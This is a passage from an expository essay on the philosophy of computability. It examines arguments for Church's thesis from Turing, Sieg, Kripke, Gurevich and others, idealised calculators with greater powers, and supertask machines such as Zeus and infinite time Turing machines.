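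Turing had a second version of the argument that does not use states of mind. The clerk can always stop, forget all about the work and come back to it later, as long as they leave a note, in some standard form, that explains how to continue. Turing then imagines a clerk who does only one step at a sitting. Each time, the clerk reads the note, carries out that step and writes the next note.

In the sum above, the note after the first column might read, "Tens column next. Carry 1." Anyone who knows how to add could take over from there. The first clerk may have been bored or distracted, but the note includes none of this, and the answer is still 83. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how rich the clerk's mind is, only on how much of it the calculation uses, and a person working from explicit instructions never uses more than they could write down. If the next step depended on something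 the clerk could not put into any note, such as a feeling that the answer must be 8, the clerk would no longer be working by rule.

In this version, Turing doesn't limit the length of the notes. If every note had to fit on a card with, say, 500 squares, there would be only finitely many possible notes, and they could replace the states of mind in the first argument. Instead, he joins the symbols on the tape and the current note into one long expression, the "state formula", and makes a new assumption, that an axiom of first-order logic can express how each state formula leads to the next. A machine can then work out the formulas one after another. An objector who accepts the notes would therefore have to describe instructions that a person can follow by rote but nobody can express in first-order logic.

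### Paper with two dimensions

Szabó remarks that Turing gives no argument for replacing the page with a tape. The replacement is easy for addition, because adding two numbers always takes three rows. It is harder for long multiplication, because the number of rows grows with the number of digits, and two four-hundred-digit numbers produce four hundred rows of working. If the tape lists the page column by column, a square and its left-hand neighbour on the page may be hundreds of squares apart on the tape, and no fixed $L$ is large enough for every input.

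If a special symbol separates the columns, a machine can still find the right row by ticking off squares alternately in the old column and the new one. Turing says it does no harm if the clerk recognises further squares immediately, provided that a Turing machine could find them by some process. So the reduction works for squared paper, although it needs more argument than the single sentence he gives it.

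Dershowitz and Gurevich question more than the squared paper. They ask how certain we can be that strings of symbols can encode every structure people calculate with, and that operations on strings can imitate every operation on those structures. For instance, a clerk might work on a diagram of dots joined by lines. One can turn the diagram into a string by numbering the dots and listing the pairs that a line joins, as in "1–2, 2–5, 5–7". But this translation starts with a diagram and ends with a string, so it belongs neither to the theory of calculating with strings nor to a theory of calculating with diagrams, and we have to rely on intuition to call it effective. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov partly avoided this problem by using machines that work directly on networks, and Gandy used nested finite sets instead of strings in his later study of machines.

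The complaint about the completeness of Turing's argument is fair, but it doesn't suggest a counterexample. Numbering dots and listing pairs is about as mechanical as a task can be. Dershowitz and Gurevich themselves found that calculations on such structures yield only recursive functions if they begin with no more than ordinary arithmetic.

### Sieg's conditions

Sieg separated what Turing assumes about people from what then follows by mathematics. As Szabó reports, he reduced the assumptions to three conditions on the clerk:

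- **Boundedness.** There is a fixed bound on the number of configurations, or arrangements of symbols, that the clerk can recognise immediately.
- **Locality.** The clerk can change only configurations that the clerk immediately recognises.
- **Determinacy.** The configuration that the clerk immediately recognises settles the next step uniquely.

Once we specify exactly what the configurations are, we can prove that a Turing machine can compute any function on the natural numbers that such a clerk can compute.

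Sieg later restated the conditions as formal axioms that don't mention tapes. A *state* $x$ is the whole situation at one moment, including the paper and the clerk's state of mind. He represents it by a finite set whose members may themselves be finite sets, and so on down. There is a finite list of kinds of small piece that the clerk can act on, and an operation $G$ that turns one small piece into another. The axioms require that every state $x$ has a next state $z$ such that:

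1. $x$ contains exactly one piece for the clerk to act on, $Cn(x)$.
2. Applying $G$ to this piece produces exactly one piece of the next state, $Dr(z,x)$.
3. The rest stays as it was: $z = (x \setminus Cn(x)) \cup Dr(z,x)$.

At the start of our sum, $Cn(x)$ consists of the squares with 7, 6 and a blank, together with the state "no carry". $G$ turns it into a piece with 7, 6 and 3 and a new state of mind. The 4 and 3 in the tens column are not part of the piece, so they stay where they are. Sieg proved that a Turing machine can imitate any system that satisfies the axioms.

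He doesn't present this as a proof of Church's thesis. He compares his axioms to those for groups in algebra, which pick out what many structures have in common. According to Boker and Dershowitz, critics including Kripke and Gurevich find nested sets too special to represent every kind of calculation faithfully. The axioms make it easier to locate a disagreement, since anyone who describes a more powerful calculator can say which axiom it breaks.

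### Calculation as deduction

The philosopher and logician Saul Kripke gave a different argument in 2013, which Boker and Dershowitz summarise and which says little about eyesight or memory. In his view, a calculation is a special kind of mathematical argument whose premises are the instructions and the input, and whose conclusion is the result. The instructions for addition include "if the digits are 7 and 6 and there is no carry, write 3 and carry 1". Enough of these instructions, together with the digits of 47 and 36, imply that the sum is 83.

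Kripke's argument has four steps:

1. If a person calculates $f(m) = n$ by rule, then "$f(m) = n$" follows from finitely many instructions together with the input.
2. First-order logic with identity can express the steps of any mathematical argument. Kripke takes this claim, known as Hilbert's thesis, as an assumption.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, whatever follows from premises in first-order logic also has a formal proof from them.
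4. A Turing machine can generate all formal proofs from those premises, one after another, until it finds one that ends in "$f(m) = n$" for some $n$. So $f$ is recursive.

Kripke credited the core of this argument to Turing, whose 1936 paper describes a machine that searches for provable formulas. Kripke's version improves on Church's step-by-step argument. Church had to assume that every step is recursive, whereas Kripke assumes that the steps can be expressed in one particular logic, and it was already known that a machine can check proofs in that logic.

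The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that this is still circular. Someone who doubts Church's thesis can imagine a stronger logic whose proofs a person can check by rule but a Turing machine can't. Rabin said he would be equally surprised by a machine more powerful than a Turing machine and by a notion of computation that first-order logic can't express. So he seems to have thought Hilbert's thesis about as secure as Church's, which makes it an odd basis for a proof of Church's thesis, though not a weak assumption.

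The halting function shows how much depends on this assumption. In second-order logic one can generalise over all *properties* of numbers as well as over numbers, and finitely many second-order axioms imply every truth of arithmetic, including every truth about which Turing machines stop. In this sense each value of $h$ follows from a finite list of premises. But the completeness theorem fails for second-order logic, and no mechanical set of proof rules yields everything that follows from the axioms. Hilbert's thesis excludes such consequences from calculation, which seems right, because the clerk can't use a consequence without some way to tell that it follows.

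### Four postulates about algorithms

Dershowitz and Gurevich set out to do what Gödel had asked for, and to do it without choosing strings, sets or any other special form for the clerk's work. They lay down four postulates about algorithms:

1. **Sequential time.** An algorithm moves from state to state in separate steps, and each state has at most one successor.
2. **Abstract state.** A state is a structure, which means a collection of objects with named functions and relations on them. All states use the same finite stock of names, and it makes no difference what the objects are, only how they are related.
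3. **Bounded exploration.** There is a fixed finite list of expressions such that any two states that agree on their values also change in the same way.
4. **Initial states.** At the start, the algorithm has only operations that are undeniably computable, such as adding, multiplying and comparing numbers.

The third postulate serves the same purpose as Turing's bounds $B$ and $L$. A step may look up $f(n)$ or $f(f(n))$, but it may not check whether some $i$ smaller than $n$ has $f(i) = f(n)$, because the number of values to inspect grows with $n$. An algorithm has to spread that search over many steps.

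Gurevich had already proved that any process satisfying the first three postulates behaves, step for step, like a program of finitely many commands of the form "if this condition holds, give that location this value". These three postulates are not enough for Church's thesis, because they also apply to ruler-and-compass constructions and to calculations with infinitely precise real numbers. They even allow an algorithm whose initial state already contains $h$ as a basic operation, so that it could look up $h(n)$ in a single step. Gurevich (2020), in *Means-Fit Effectivity*, explains that the earlier postulates were meant mainly for engineering, where an algorithm uses whatever tools are available. For Church's thesis, the algorithm must begin with only its input and some basic operations. The fourth postulate adds this requirement, and the authors then prove that every function on the natural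 numbers that such an algorithm computes is recursive.

Critics have attacked the last part of the proof and the fourth postulate. To finish the proof, the authors say that one could clearly write any of these programs in a standard programming language. Sieg replied in 2012 that doing so is a good exercise for any one program, but that claiming it can be done for all of them tacitly assumes Church's thesis. Szabó adds that the list of permitted operations looks arbitrary. Boker and Dershowitz accept that the 2008 version involves some circularity, but point to their own 2005 version, which requires only that the initial state contain finite data and reaches the same class of functions.

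The arbitrary list is probably the lesser problem. Anyone can add on paper, and a longer list of recursive operations would not change the result. An opponent of Church's thesis would have to add an operation that is *not* recursive and insist that people can perform it by rule. The postulates exclude such an operation but do not show that none exists. Like other attempted proofs, this one needs a further thesis that every effective method satisfies its assumptions. Gurevich thinks that his postulates capture the classical, step-by-step algorithm, but that no definition can capture algorithms in the most general sense.

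### Whether this amounts to a proof

Turing didn't think his argument was a proof. He wrote that all arguments of this kind are bound to be appeals to intuition and are "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Church's 1941 admission that Turing's analysis had "a more immediate intuitive appeal" than his own, and Gödel's verdict that it was correct "beyond any doubt". In 1988 Gandy went further and called it a proof of the theorem that a Turing machine can compute any function that a human being can calculate by following a fixed routine. Szabó writes that nobody else in the literature takes this view, but Boker and Dershowitz list Mendelson and the philosopher Stewart Shapiro as holding it too.

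People disagree about the first step, from "this person is calculating by rule" to "this person keeps within the bounds", and about whether an argument for that step can be part of a proof. Nobody disputes the mathematics that follows from the bounds.

Mendelson argued in 1990 that a claim linking an informal notion to an exact one can be proved, because the contrast between the two kinds of notion is overdrawn. Mathematicians define recursive functions in terms of functions, and functions in terms of sets, and he thought the notion of a set was more familiar than that of an effective calculation but no clearer. As an example, he proved the converse of Church's thesis, that a person can calculate every recursive function. Every recursive function can be built from a few simple functions by a few operations. A person can plainly calculate the simple functions, and applying the operations to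 calculable functions yields only calculable functions. Mendelson called this "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics". He admitted that it isn't a proof in standard set theory, and concluded that there is more to mathematics than set theory.

The philosopher Janet Folina answered him in 1998. She agreed that mathematicians seldom write out a complete formal proof, but they usually call an argument a proof only if they believe somebody could formalise it. She also held that nobody can prove that an informal notion has a single exact counterpart. She considered Church's thesis well supported and probably part of mathematics, since a statement can belong to mathematics without being provable. She thought Mendelson and Shapiro had confused whether the thesis belongs to mathematics with whether it can be proved.

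Mendelson's example is a good one, but it supports less than he needs. To prove the converse, we have to recognise that certain particular methods are effective, which we can do by looking at them. Church's thesis requires a claim about *every* effective method, including those nobody has thought of. Kripke likewise said that the converse has a rigorous intuitive proof, and he needed Hilbert's thesis for the other direction. Turing comes closer than a survey of known methods could, because he argues from what any step on paper must be like, but his argument still relies on our agreeing with that description of a step.

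Shapiro counts any argument as a proof if it is rationally compelling and should thoroughly convince a mathematician. By 2015 he accepted that even the best formalisation would leave an "intuitive or perhaps philosophical residue" in the claim that it fits the original notion. So he and Folina seem to disagree mainly about the word "proof". Whether or not the argument for Church's thesis is called a proof, someone who believes they have a counterexample would still have to describe a person who calculates by rule, yet has no fixed limit on how many squares they can take in at a glance, needs infinitely many states of mind, or follows instructions that no first-order language can express.

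## A calculator with more time, memory and perception than any person

Turing's clerk never dies, runs out of paper or makes a mistake. No real person is like that, so a critic can complain that Church's thesis, on the human reading, isn't really about human beings. The complaint also suggests a way to attack the thesis. If logicians may lengthen the clerk's life as they please, someone else may improve the clerk's eyesight or memory, and perhaps the improved clerk could calculate the halting function $h$.

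### Numbers too long to write down

Ackermann's function shows how far the clerk is from a real person. The usual version today has two arguments and goes back to the Hungarian logician Rózsa Péter:

$$A(0,n) = n + 1, \qquad A(m+1,0) = A(m,1), \qquad A(m+1,n+1) = A(m, A(m+1,n)).$$

A pupil can follow these equations by rote. $A(1,1)$ becomes $A(0,A(1,0))$, then $A(0,A(0,1))$, then $A(0,2)$, which is 3. But small arguments soon give large values. $A(4,0)$ is 13, $A(4,1)$ is 65,533, and $A(4,2)$ is $2^{65536} - 3$, which has 19,729 digits.

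Those digits would fit on about seven printed pages, but nobody could reach them from the equations alone. Each step raises the largest number on the page by at most 1, so the clerk needs at least about $2^{65536}$ steps. A person who notices the pattern can instead start from 1, double it 65,536 times and subtract 3. This requires writing some 650 million digits, which takes about twenty years at one digit a second, day and night. The next value, $A(4,3)$, is $2^{2^{65536}} - 3$. The number of digits in it is itself 19,728 digits long, while the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly $10^{80}$, is only about 81 digits long.

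The formula with the two powers equals $A(4,3)$, but logicians usually want the answer as a numeral. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten, in *Human-Effective Computability*, require both the input and the value to be in a standard notation. Without a requirement like this, a person could answer "What is $h(7)$?" by writing "$h(7)$", which names the right number.

Mendelson answered this kind of objection in 1963, in a passage that Sicard-Ramírez (2024) quotes in *The Church-Turing-Kleene Thesis*. An effective computation must end after finitely many steps, but "there is no bound on the number of steps". Mendelson therefore thought that human beings may be unable to compute some effectively computable functions, but that this has "nothing to do with Church's thesis".

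He seems right. Ackermann's function is recursive, so if people can't calculate it, that counts against the converse claim, that every recursive function is effectively calculable. The critic's standard is also too strict to be useful. By that standard people can't add 1, because some numbers have more digits than there are atoms to write them with. There is also no obvious point at which numbers become too large to write down, since anyone who can write down a number can presumably write down the next one.

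The remaining question is whether the clerk is still a person. In a textbook that Shagrir quotes, George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey write that the thesis concerns what "men or machines" could compute "if limitations on time, speed, and material were overcome". Removing those limitations doesn't change any single step. Even when calculating $A(4,3)$, the clerk at each step only reads a few symbols, changes one or moves a short way along the tape, and a child can do that. So "a person can calculate $A$" means that a person could take each step, and that finitely many steps lead to the value for every input. This is still a claim about people, but it concerns whether they can take each step, not whether they could finish in a lifetime.

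The assumption that the clerk never errs is harder to defend as just an extension of abilities people already have. Suppose a careful person gets one digit in a million wrong. The chance of writing 650 million digits without a slip is then about 1 in $10^{282}$, and a longer life only brings more slips. Checking the work helps, but it can't make a real person infallible. The assumption is still harmless, because the instructions determine which digit is correct at each point, so we can describe the result of following them even if nobody ever manages to do so.

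Unlimited time doesn't give the clerk the halting function $h$ either, because the clerk would still have to know when it is safe to stop waiting and write 0. Suppose there were a recursive function $r$ such that $M_n$, started on $n$, either stops within $r(n)$ steps or never stops. The clerk could work out $r(n)$, carry out that many steps, and write 0 if the machine was still running. Then $h$ would be recursive, which it isn't, so there is no such $r$. Even $A(n,n)$ steps, already an unimaginable number for $n = 4$, is too short a wait for some machine that eventually stops.

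### Searches that must end

Péter had a subtler doubt about whether people can calculate every recursive function. She questioned how the clerk could know that a calculation would end. She did not object to idealisation itself, and wrote elsewhere that it is always involved when people apply a general mathematical theory to practical problems. She presented her doubt in 1957 at a colloquium in Amsterdam on constructive mathematics, in which a proof that something exists has to supply a way of finding it. *Péter on Church's Thesis, Constructivity and Computers* (Szabó, 2021) connects Péter's talk with her earlier work on recursive functions and her later work on computers.

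In one method, a clerk is given $n$ and goes through $n+1$, $n+2$ and so on until he reaches a prime $p$ for which $p+2$ is also prime, then writes down $p$. For $n = 20$, he passes over 23, because 25 isn't prime, and stops at 29, because 31 is. The search ends for every $n$ only if there are infinitely many such pairs of primes, which is the twin prime conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the function is recursive and the method is effective, whether or not anybody can prove it. But without a proof, the clerk can't be sure, when starting each search, that it will end.

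The definition of a recursive function requires that, for every input, there *exists* a derivation of the value from the equations. Péter's objection turns on the word "exists", which has two readings:

- On the ordinary reading, a derivation can exist even though nobody has any way of knowing that it does. A constructive mathematician will then deny that people can effectively calculate the function.
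- On the constructive reading, a derivation exists for every input only if we have a method for finding it. But a method for finding something for every input is just what the definition was supposed to explain, so the definition is circular.

Arend Heyting, the Dutch logician who organised the colloquium, later raised a similar worry about circularity. Church had anticipated the point in a footnote to his 1936 paper. He wrote that readers who insist on a constructive proof that the search will end should take "exists" constructively, and he left them to decide what that involves. This reading provides the assurance they want, but it creates the circularity.

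An earlier definition of the recursive functions was stricter. According to Szabó's dissertation, the French logician Jacques Herbrand wanted a *finitist* proof, one that uses only elementary and concrete reasoning, that the equations defining a function determine a value for every input. Gödel's 1934 definition required only that they do so. Sieg calls this change "absolutely crucial" because it separated the recursive functions from any restricted notion of proof.

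Kleene explained in 1936 why no mechanical test could restore the assurance that a calculation will finish. Suppose a clerk could list, by rule, all the sets of equations that yield a value for every input, and only those. Call the functions they define $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and so on. The clerk could then calculate $f_n(n) + 1$ for any $n$, by finding the $n$-th set of equations, working out its value at $n$ and adding 1. This function differs from every $f_n$ at the input $n$, so it isn't on the list, even though the clerk can calculate it. Any mechanical list of methods that are sure to finish therefore leaves out some calculable function, just as the primitive recursive functions leave out Ackermann's. A definition that covers every calculable function has to include searches that come with no guarantee of finishing.

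Péter conceded that the difference between the two readings might matter little in practice, because every recursive function anyone had come across belonged to one of the special types defined by particular kinds of recursion, which mathematicians accepted as constructive. If she was right in principle, people can effectively calculate *fewer* functions than Turing machines compute. The converse of Church's thesis would then fail, but the thesis itself would be unaffected. The circle also matters little if we follow Post and treat the thesis as a claim rather than a definition, because a claim can connect two notions without explaining either. Constructive mathematicians can also manage without the definition. Coquand, in *Recursive functions and constructive mathematics*, credits Errett Bishop's 1967 book with the rediscovery that constructive mathematics can be rigorous without the theory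 of recursive functions.

### Greater powers, but still finite ones

So far the clerk has had only more time and paper than we have. We can next imagine a being that also has a larger mind and a wider field of view. It distinguishes 10 symbols, counting the blank, sees 5 squares at a glance and has 100 relevant states of mind.

Five squares can show $10^5$ different arrangements of symbols, so the being can face at most

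$$100 \times 10^5 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

situations, and its table needs no more rows than that. Nobody could memorise ten million rows, but an ordinary Turing machine can imitate the table as it imitated the clerk's, because that construction works for any finite limits, however large.

The being gains speed. To check whether a row of 1,000 symbols reads the same backwards, it can keep one observed square at the left end, send another to the right end, and then move both inwards while it compares the symbols. This takes about 2,000 moves. A machine that scans one square at a time gets the same answer, but it has to carry each symbol in its state to the matching square on the other side of the row. This takes about 250,000 moves, even if the machine carries a symbol on every crossing.

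The being's table can also include some values of the halting function. Someone who knew the right values for every number that fits into five squares, of which there are at most 100,000, could write the rows so that the being gives those answers at a glance. For larger numbers it would need a general method, and since a Turing machine can imitate everything it does, it must fail for some $n$.

A being that takes in a billion squares at once would need a table of $100 \times 10^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ rows. The table would not fit in the universe, but the same argument still applies. We therefore don't have to measure human eyesight or memory before accepting Church's thesis. A species with a thousand times our powers could calculate exactly the same functions as we can, provided that its limits stay the same for every input.

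### Infinitely many symbols or states

Things change completely if one of the limits disappears. Give the being a separate symbol $\sigma_n$ for every natural number $n$, each small enough for one square, and a table with infinitely many rows. For any function $f$ whatever, it then needs only one line:

$$\text{on seeing } \sigma_n, \text{ write } \sigma_{f(n)} \text{ and stop.}$$

The being calculates $h(n)$ in one step. It looks at $\sigma_n$ and writes $\sigma_1$ if the table has a 1 in that row and $\sigma_0$ if it has a 0.

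Infinitely many states of mind do just as well, even with ordinary strokes for symbols. Start the being in state $q_0$ on the leftmost of $n$ strokes and give it these instructions for every $j$:

| State | Scanning a stroke | Scanning a blank |
|---|---|---|
| $q_j$ | erase it, move right, go to $q_{j+1}$ | write $h(j)$ and stop |

This resembles the machine that distinguished odd from even numbers, except that the being always remembers how many strokes it has passed. After $n$ strokes it is in state $q_n$, reaches the blank and writes $h(n)$. Unlimited perception would also work, because a being that could take in any row of strokes at a glance could have a separate answer ready for each length.

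Such a being can calculate more than any Turing machine, but it makes calculability trivial, because it can calculate *every* function on the natural numbers, including functions that no finite text describes. It can also solve every yes-or-no problem about natural numbers. The one-line instruction abbreviates infinitely many instructions, one for each $n$, and for $h$ no finite set of ordinary instructions can replace them. The procedure therefore fails the first condition on an effective method, that it consist of finitely many exact instructions.

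The being's extra power comes from its infinite table of instructions, not from its infinitely many symbols. Suppose it can only replace a symbol with the next or previous one in the series and check whether a symbol is $\sigma_0$. With a finite list of such instructions, it computes only recursive functions, because a Turing machine can write each $\sigma_n$ as a row of $n$ strokes and carry out the same steps.

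Turing excluded the infinite alphabet on other grounds, since the clerk would confuse symbols that differ by too little ink. His argument holds however sharp the clerk's eyes are, unless they are perfect. If the clerk can make out a grid of 100 by 100 dots in each square, there are at most $2^{10{,}000}$ distinguishable symbols. Eyes ten times sharper would raise the limit to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, still a finite number.

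With perfect eyesight, a single mark could hold the entire halting function. Let the length of a stroke, as a fraction of the width of its square, be a decimal whose digits are the values of $h$ in order. The being would read off $h(n)$ by measuring the stroke accurately enough. But a stroke with a mistake in the millionth decimal place differs from the right one by only one part in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$, and an eye with any limit at all would sooner or later take the wrong stroke for the right one. (Someone would also have to draw the stroke.)

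Turing's argument assumes that the squares stay the same size. If larger numbers can have larger symbols, there can be infinitely many symbols that are easy to tell apart, such as ordinary numerals. But the clerk can't take in a long numeral at a glance. The clerk has to read it piece by piece, and each piece is one of a finite set.

### What the bounds rest on

Logicians let the clerk have as much time and paper as the work requires, but still limit the clerk's eyesight and memory. This can look arbitrary, since poor eyesight seems as much a practical limitation as a short life. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten report Kreisel's view that the informal and the mathematical notions of computability differ significantly in how they idealise the person or system that follows the rules. They themselves consider finding the right idealisations crucial to the success of Turing's analysis.

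The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether Turing's bounds rest on the limitations of human senses and the human mind, or on something else, such as the nature of effective methods. It refers to work by Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir, who compare Turing's and Gödel's views in *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind* (2013). If the bounds rest on human limitations, a function is effectively calculable because people can calculate it, whereas if they rest on the nature of effective methods, people can calculate it because there is a finite method for it.

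Turing's words support the first answer. He gave his machines only finitely many states because, he said, human memory is necessarily limited, and he defended the finite alphabet by arguing that a clerk would confuse some symbols if there were infinitely many. In his earlier paper, Shagrir finds the bounds convincing when they are based on the limits of human senses and cognition. Szabó also reads Turing as starting from the cognitive limitations of a human computer, whereas Gandy later used physical principles to limit machines.

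If this is right, Church's thesis depends on facts about our species, and it might be false if human memory had no limit. Gödel suspected that the number of states a mind can have might grow without limit. A being with different finite limits would still calculate the same functions as we do if it could take the basic steps and had enough paper. A being with an infinite table would calculate $h$, but this wouldn't refute the thesis, because the thesis is about human beings. A creature whose notes faded within the hour and whose memory was no better than ours couldn't finish long sums, so a narrower thesis would apply to it.

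The second answer starts from the method, which someone has to be able to state in full before anyone chooses an input. A finite list of instructions then has to cover infinitely many inputs. This explains why time and eyesight get different treatment. With more time, the clerk applies the instructions on the list more times. With eyesight that improves without limit, the clerk keeps meeting new kinds of situation, each of which may need an instruction that isn't on the list. Turing's second version of his argument, in which the clerk writes a note explaining how to continue, fits this answer better than his remarks about memory do.

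On this view, the bounds apply to any being that works by rule, human or not, so discoveries about human eyesight do not affect them. A being with infinitely many unrelated instructions may produce every value of $h$, but it has no effective method for $h$, because an effective method is finite by definition. The creature with fading notes has the same effectively calculable functions as we do, although it is bad at calculating them.

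The second answer better explains why the bounds are finite. It also explains why their exact size doesn't matter, which is a little surprising if they come from particular human weaknesses. But finiteness alone doesn't exclude enough. The rule "write 1 if $M_n$ stops on $n$, and 0 if it doesn't", which was already a problem for Church's step-by-step argument, is a single finite instruction. We reject it as a basic step because nobody can carry it out by rote. So the choice of basic steps still depends on what people can do, even if the idea of a method explains the finite list.

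A non-human being that could see at a glance whether a machine will ever stop would find this instruction as easy as we find copying a digit. On the first answer, this wouldn't show that $h$ is effectively calculable, because people can't do what the being does. Someone who prefers the second answer has to decide whether the being's glance counts as a step in a method, and requiring methods to be finite doesn't settle that.

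## A calculator who completes infinitely many steps

With unlimited time, the clerk can find where the halting function $h$ is 1 but not where it is 0, because nobody can finish a calculation that never ends. In their textbook *Computability and Logic*, Boolos and Jeffrey imagine a being called Zeus who can finish one. Zeus works one step at a time, but each step takes him half as long as the one before.

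### The halting function in one minute

To find $h(n)$, Zeus copies out the table of $M_n$ and then acts the machine out. The first step takes half a minute, the second a quarter of a minute, the third an eighth, and so on. After $k$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots + \frac{1}{2^k} = 1 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

minutes have passed, so Zeus takes every one of infinitely many steps before the minute is up. A flag next to the tape starts in the lowered position. If $M_n$ stops, Zeus raises the flag and leaves it up. When the minute is over, Zeus looks at the flag and writes 1 if it is up and 0 if it is down.

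If $M_n$ stops, it stops at some particular step, so the flag goes up before the minute ends, however many steps it takes. So if the flag is still down after a minute, $M_n$ never stops. The being with an infinite table also obtained every value of $h$, but Zeus does it with a finite list of instructions, finitely many symbols and finitely many states of mind.

The idea is older than the theory of Turing machines. *Accelerating Turing Machines* (Copeland, 2002) traces it to a lecture that Bertrand Russell gave in Boston in 1914 about Zeno's paradox of the runner who must cover half the course, then half of what remains, and so on. In 1927 the mathematician Hermann Weyl described a machine that delivers its first result after half a minute, the next a quarter of a minute later, and so on. He noted that it could settle whether a natural number with any given property exists. Russell applied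 the idea to a person in 1936, in reply to the philosopher Alice Ambrose, who had written that running through the whole decimal expansion of π is logically impossible. He said it was only "medically impossible", since a man's skill might increase so fast that each operation took half as long as the last.

The obstacle is physical as well as medical. If the squares on the tape are a centimetre wide, Zeus has to move the pencil faster than light by the 41st step. But before considering physics, we should ask whether the story makes sense at all.

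### Thomson's lamp

In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson argued that nobody could complete a *supertask*, his word for an infinite series of tasks. He imagined a reading lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp is off at first. Somebody presses the button once in the first minute, once in the next half-minute, and so on, so that after two minutes they have pressed it infinitely many times. Thomson argued that the lamp can't then be on, because they never turned it on without turning it off again. It can't be off either, because they did turn it on, and after that they never turned it off without turning it on again.

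Paul Benacerraf found the mistake in 1962. The instructions determine the lamp's state at every moment before the two minutes are up, but not at two minutes or later, so either state is then consistent with them. Thomson agreed, and in 1970 he called his own argument "worthless". But he still thought that anyone who believes in such machines must be able to say what state they end up in.

The flag's final position seems easy to determine because, unlike the lamp, which changes infinitely often, the flag changes at most once. If it goes up after 31 steps, it stays up for the rest of the minute, and we would expect it to be up when the minute ends.

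Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, objects that this expectation is an extra assumption. By Benacerraf's reasoning, what the flag does during the minute implies nothing about its state afterwards. We could add a principle that only Zeus's actions ever change the flag, but then we could apply the same principle to a display on which Zeus writes the digits of π, each replacing the one before. After the minute, the display would have to show a digit that nothing had replaced. This would be the last digit of π, but π has no last digit. Müller concludes that such a machine either has no output or involves a contradiction.

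He also looks for a principle that would allow the flag but not the display. He considers three, but each also rules out the flag: that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes, that nothing can have infinitely many effects, and that whatever changes infinitely often must then cease to exist.

A weaker principle seems to be enough, namely that if something has stopped changing before the minute ends, it is in the same state when the minute ends. This determines where the flag is but not the state of the lamp or the display. Müller would probably reply that a lowered flag counts as an output only if all the infinitely many steps caused it to be down. That demand looks too strong. If a smoke alarm works, a householder can infer from its silence that there was no fire in the night, without supposing that the hours without a fire caused the silence.

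The diagonal argument shows that no Turing machine computes $h$, but it does not rule Zeus out, even though he follows a Turing machine's table. Copeland's *Even Turing Machines Can Compute Uncomputable Functions* (1998) explains why, using a machine with a hooter instead of a flag. The argument needs an entry in the table at which the machine gives the answer 0. Zeus's table for acting out $M_n$ has no such entry, because the answer is 0 if the flag is still down when the minute ends. If we added a device that looks at the flag after a minute and then stops, the result would not be a Turing machine, so it would not be among the machines that $h$ is about.

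Looking at the flag is therefore essential. Shagrir (2004), in *Super-tasks, accelerating Turing machines and uncomputability*, concludes that speeding up a Turing machine does not by itself enable it to solve the halting problem. Copeland and Shagrir (2011), in *Do accelerating Turing machines compute the uncomputable?*, trace the remaining disagreement to different uses of "Turing machine" and "compute".

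### Carrying on after infinitely many steps

If Zeus can look at the flag after infinitely many steps, he can presumably then do something else. In *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (2000), the logicians Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis worked out what such a calculator could do, using a model that Jeffrey Kidder defined in 1989. They number the stages of a calculation with *ordinals*, which continue the natural numbers. Stage $\omega$ comes after the stages 0, 1, 2, 3, … and is followed by $\omega + 1$, $\omega + 2$ and so on. Stage $\omega + \omega$ comes after all of those. Stages such as $\omega$ and $\omega + \omega$, which come after infinitely many others but directly after none, are called limit stages.

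At ordinary stages the machine follows its table as usual. The table can't say how to get to a limit stage, because there is no stage just before it, so Hamkins and Lewis add a rule:

1. The head returns to the first square.
2. The machine goes into a special "limit" state.
3. If the symbol in a square has settled on 0 or on 1, the square keeps that symbol. If it has changed back and forth without end, the square gets a 1.

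To compute $h(n)$, the machine simulates $M_n$. If $M_n$ stops, the machine writes 1 and stops. If the machine enters the limit state, $M_n$ has run through infinitely many steps without stopping, so the machine writes 0 and stops, using an entry that the table previously lacked.

The third part of the rule keeps any value that has settled, such as the flag's, and chooses arbitrarily but consistently for the rest. If we write 1 for "on", Thomson's lamp ends up on under this rule.

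This choice lets the machine settle the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The machine goes through the numbers in order, and whenever it finds a pair it changes a certain square from 0 to 1 and immediately back to 0. If there are only finitely many pairs, the square eventually stays at 0, so it holds 0 at stage $\omega$. If there are infinitely many, it holds 1. A single run of $M_n$ with a flag raised once couldn't settle the question, because no one pair of primes proves or refutes the conjecture.

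With more limit stages, the machine can decide whether any given statement of arithmetic is true. To test "there is an $n$ such that …", it tries every $n$ in turn, and each trial may take infinitely many steps.

The machine can also answer questions that no statement of arithmetic expresses. Hamkins and Lewis show how it can find out whether an ordering of the natural numbers is a *well-order*, which means that every collection of one or more numbers has a first member in the ordering. The infinite tape holds a complete description of the ordering, with one square for each pair of numbers. The machine searches for the first number of all, keeping its best guess so far on the tape, and flashes a square on and off each time the guess changes. If the square holds 1 at the limit, the guess never settled and the ordering is not a well-order. Otherwise the machine erases the number it found and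 searches for the first of those that remain. It repeats this through as many limit stages as it needs, until no numbers are left or a search fails. By answering this question, the machine can answer a large class of others.

These machines also have a halting problem of their own, and the diagonal argument shows that none of them can solve it, since here the answer 0 does come at a definite stage. *Toward higher-order infinite time Turing machines* (2025) takes up the same question of how a machine reaches a limit stage, to extend the model.

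### Why the number of steps matters

The model is consistent, and Hogarth (1994) says the same of Zeus in *Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability*. Whether Zeus refutes Church's thesis depends on the condition that an effective method take finitely many steps, because Zeus takes infinitely many steps for a machine that never stops.

Copeland observes that people often fail to distinguish the requirement that a calculation take finitely many steps from the requirement that it take a finite amount of time. Zeus meets only the second requirement. To a critic, requiring finitely many steps may look like a way of saving the thesis. Copeland says that the medical impossibility of Russell's calculator matters no more than real human computers running out of paper and dying. Boolos and Jeffrey list speed among the limitations that the thesis sets aside, so they can't object that Zeus is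 too fast.

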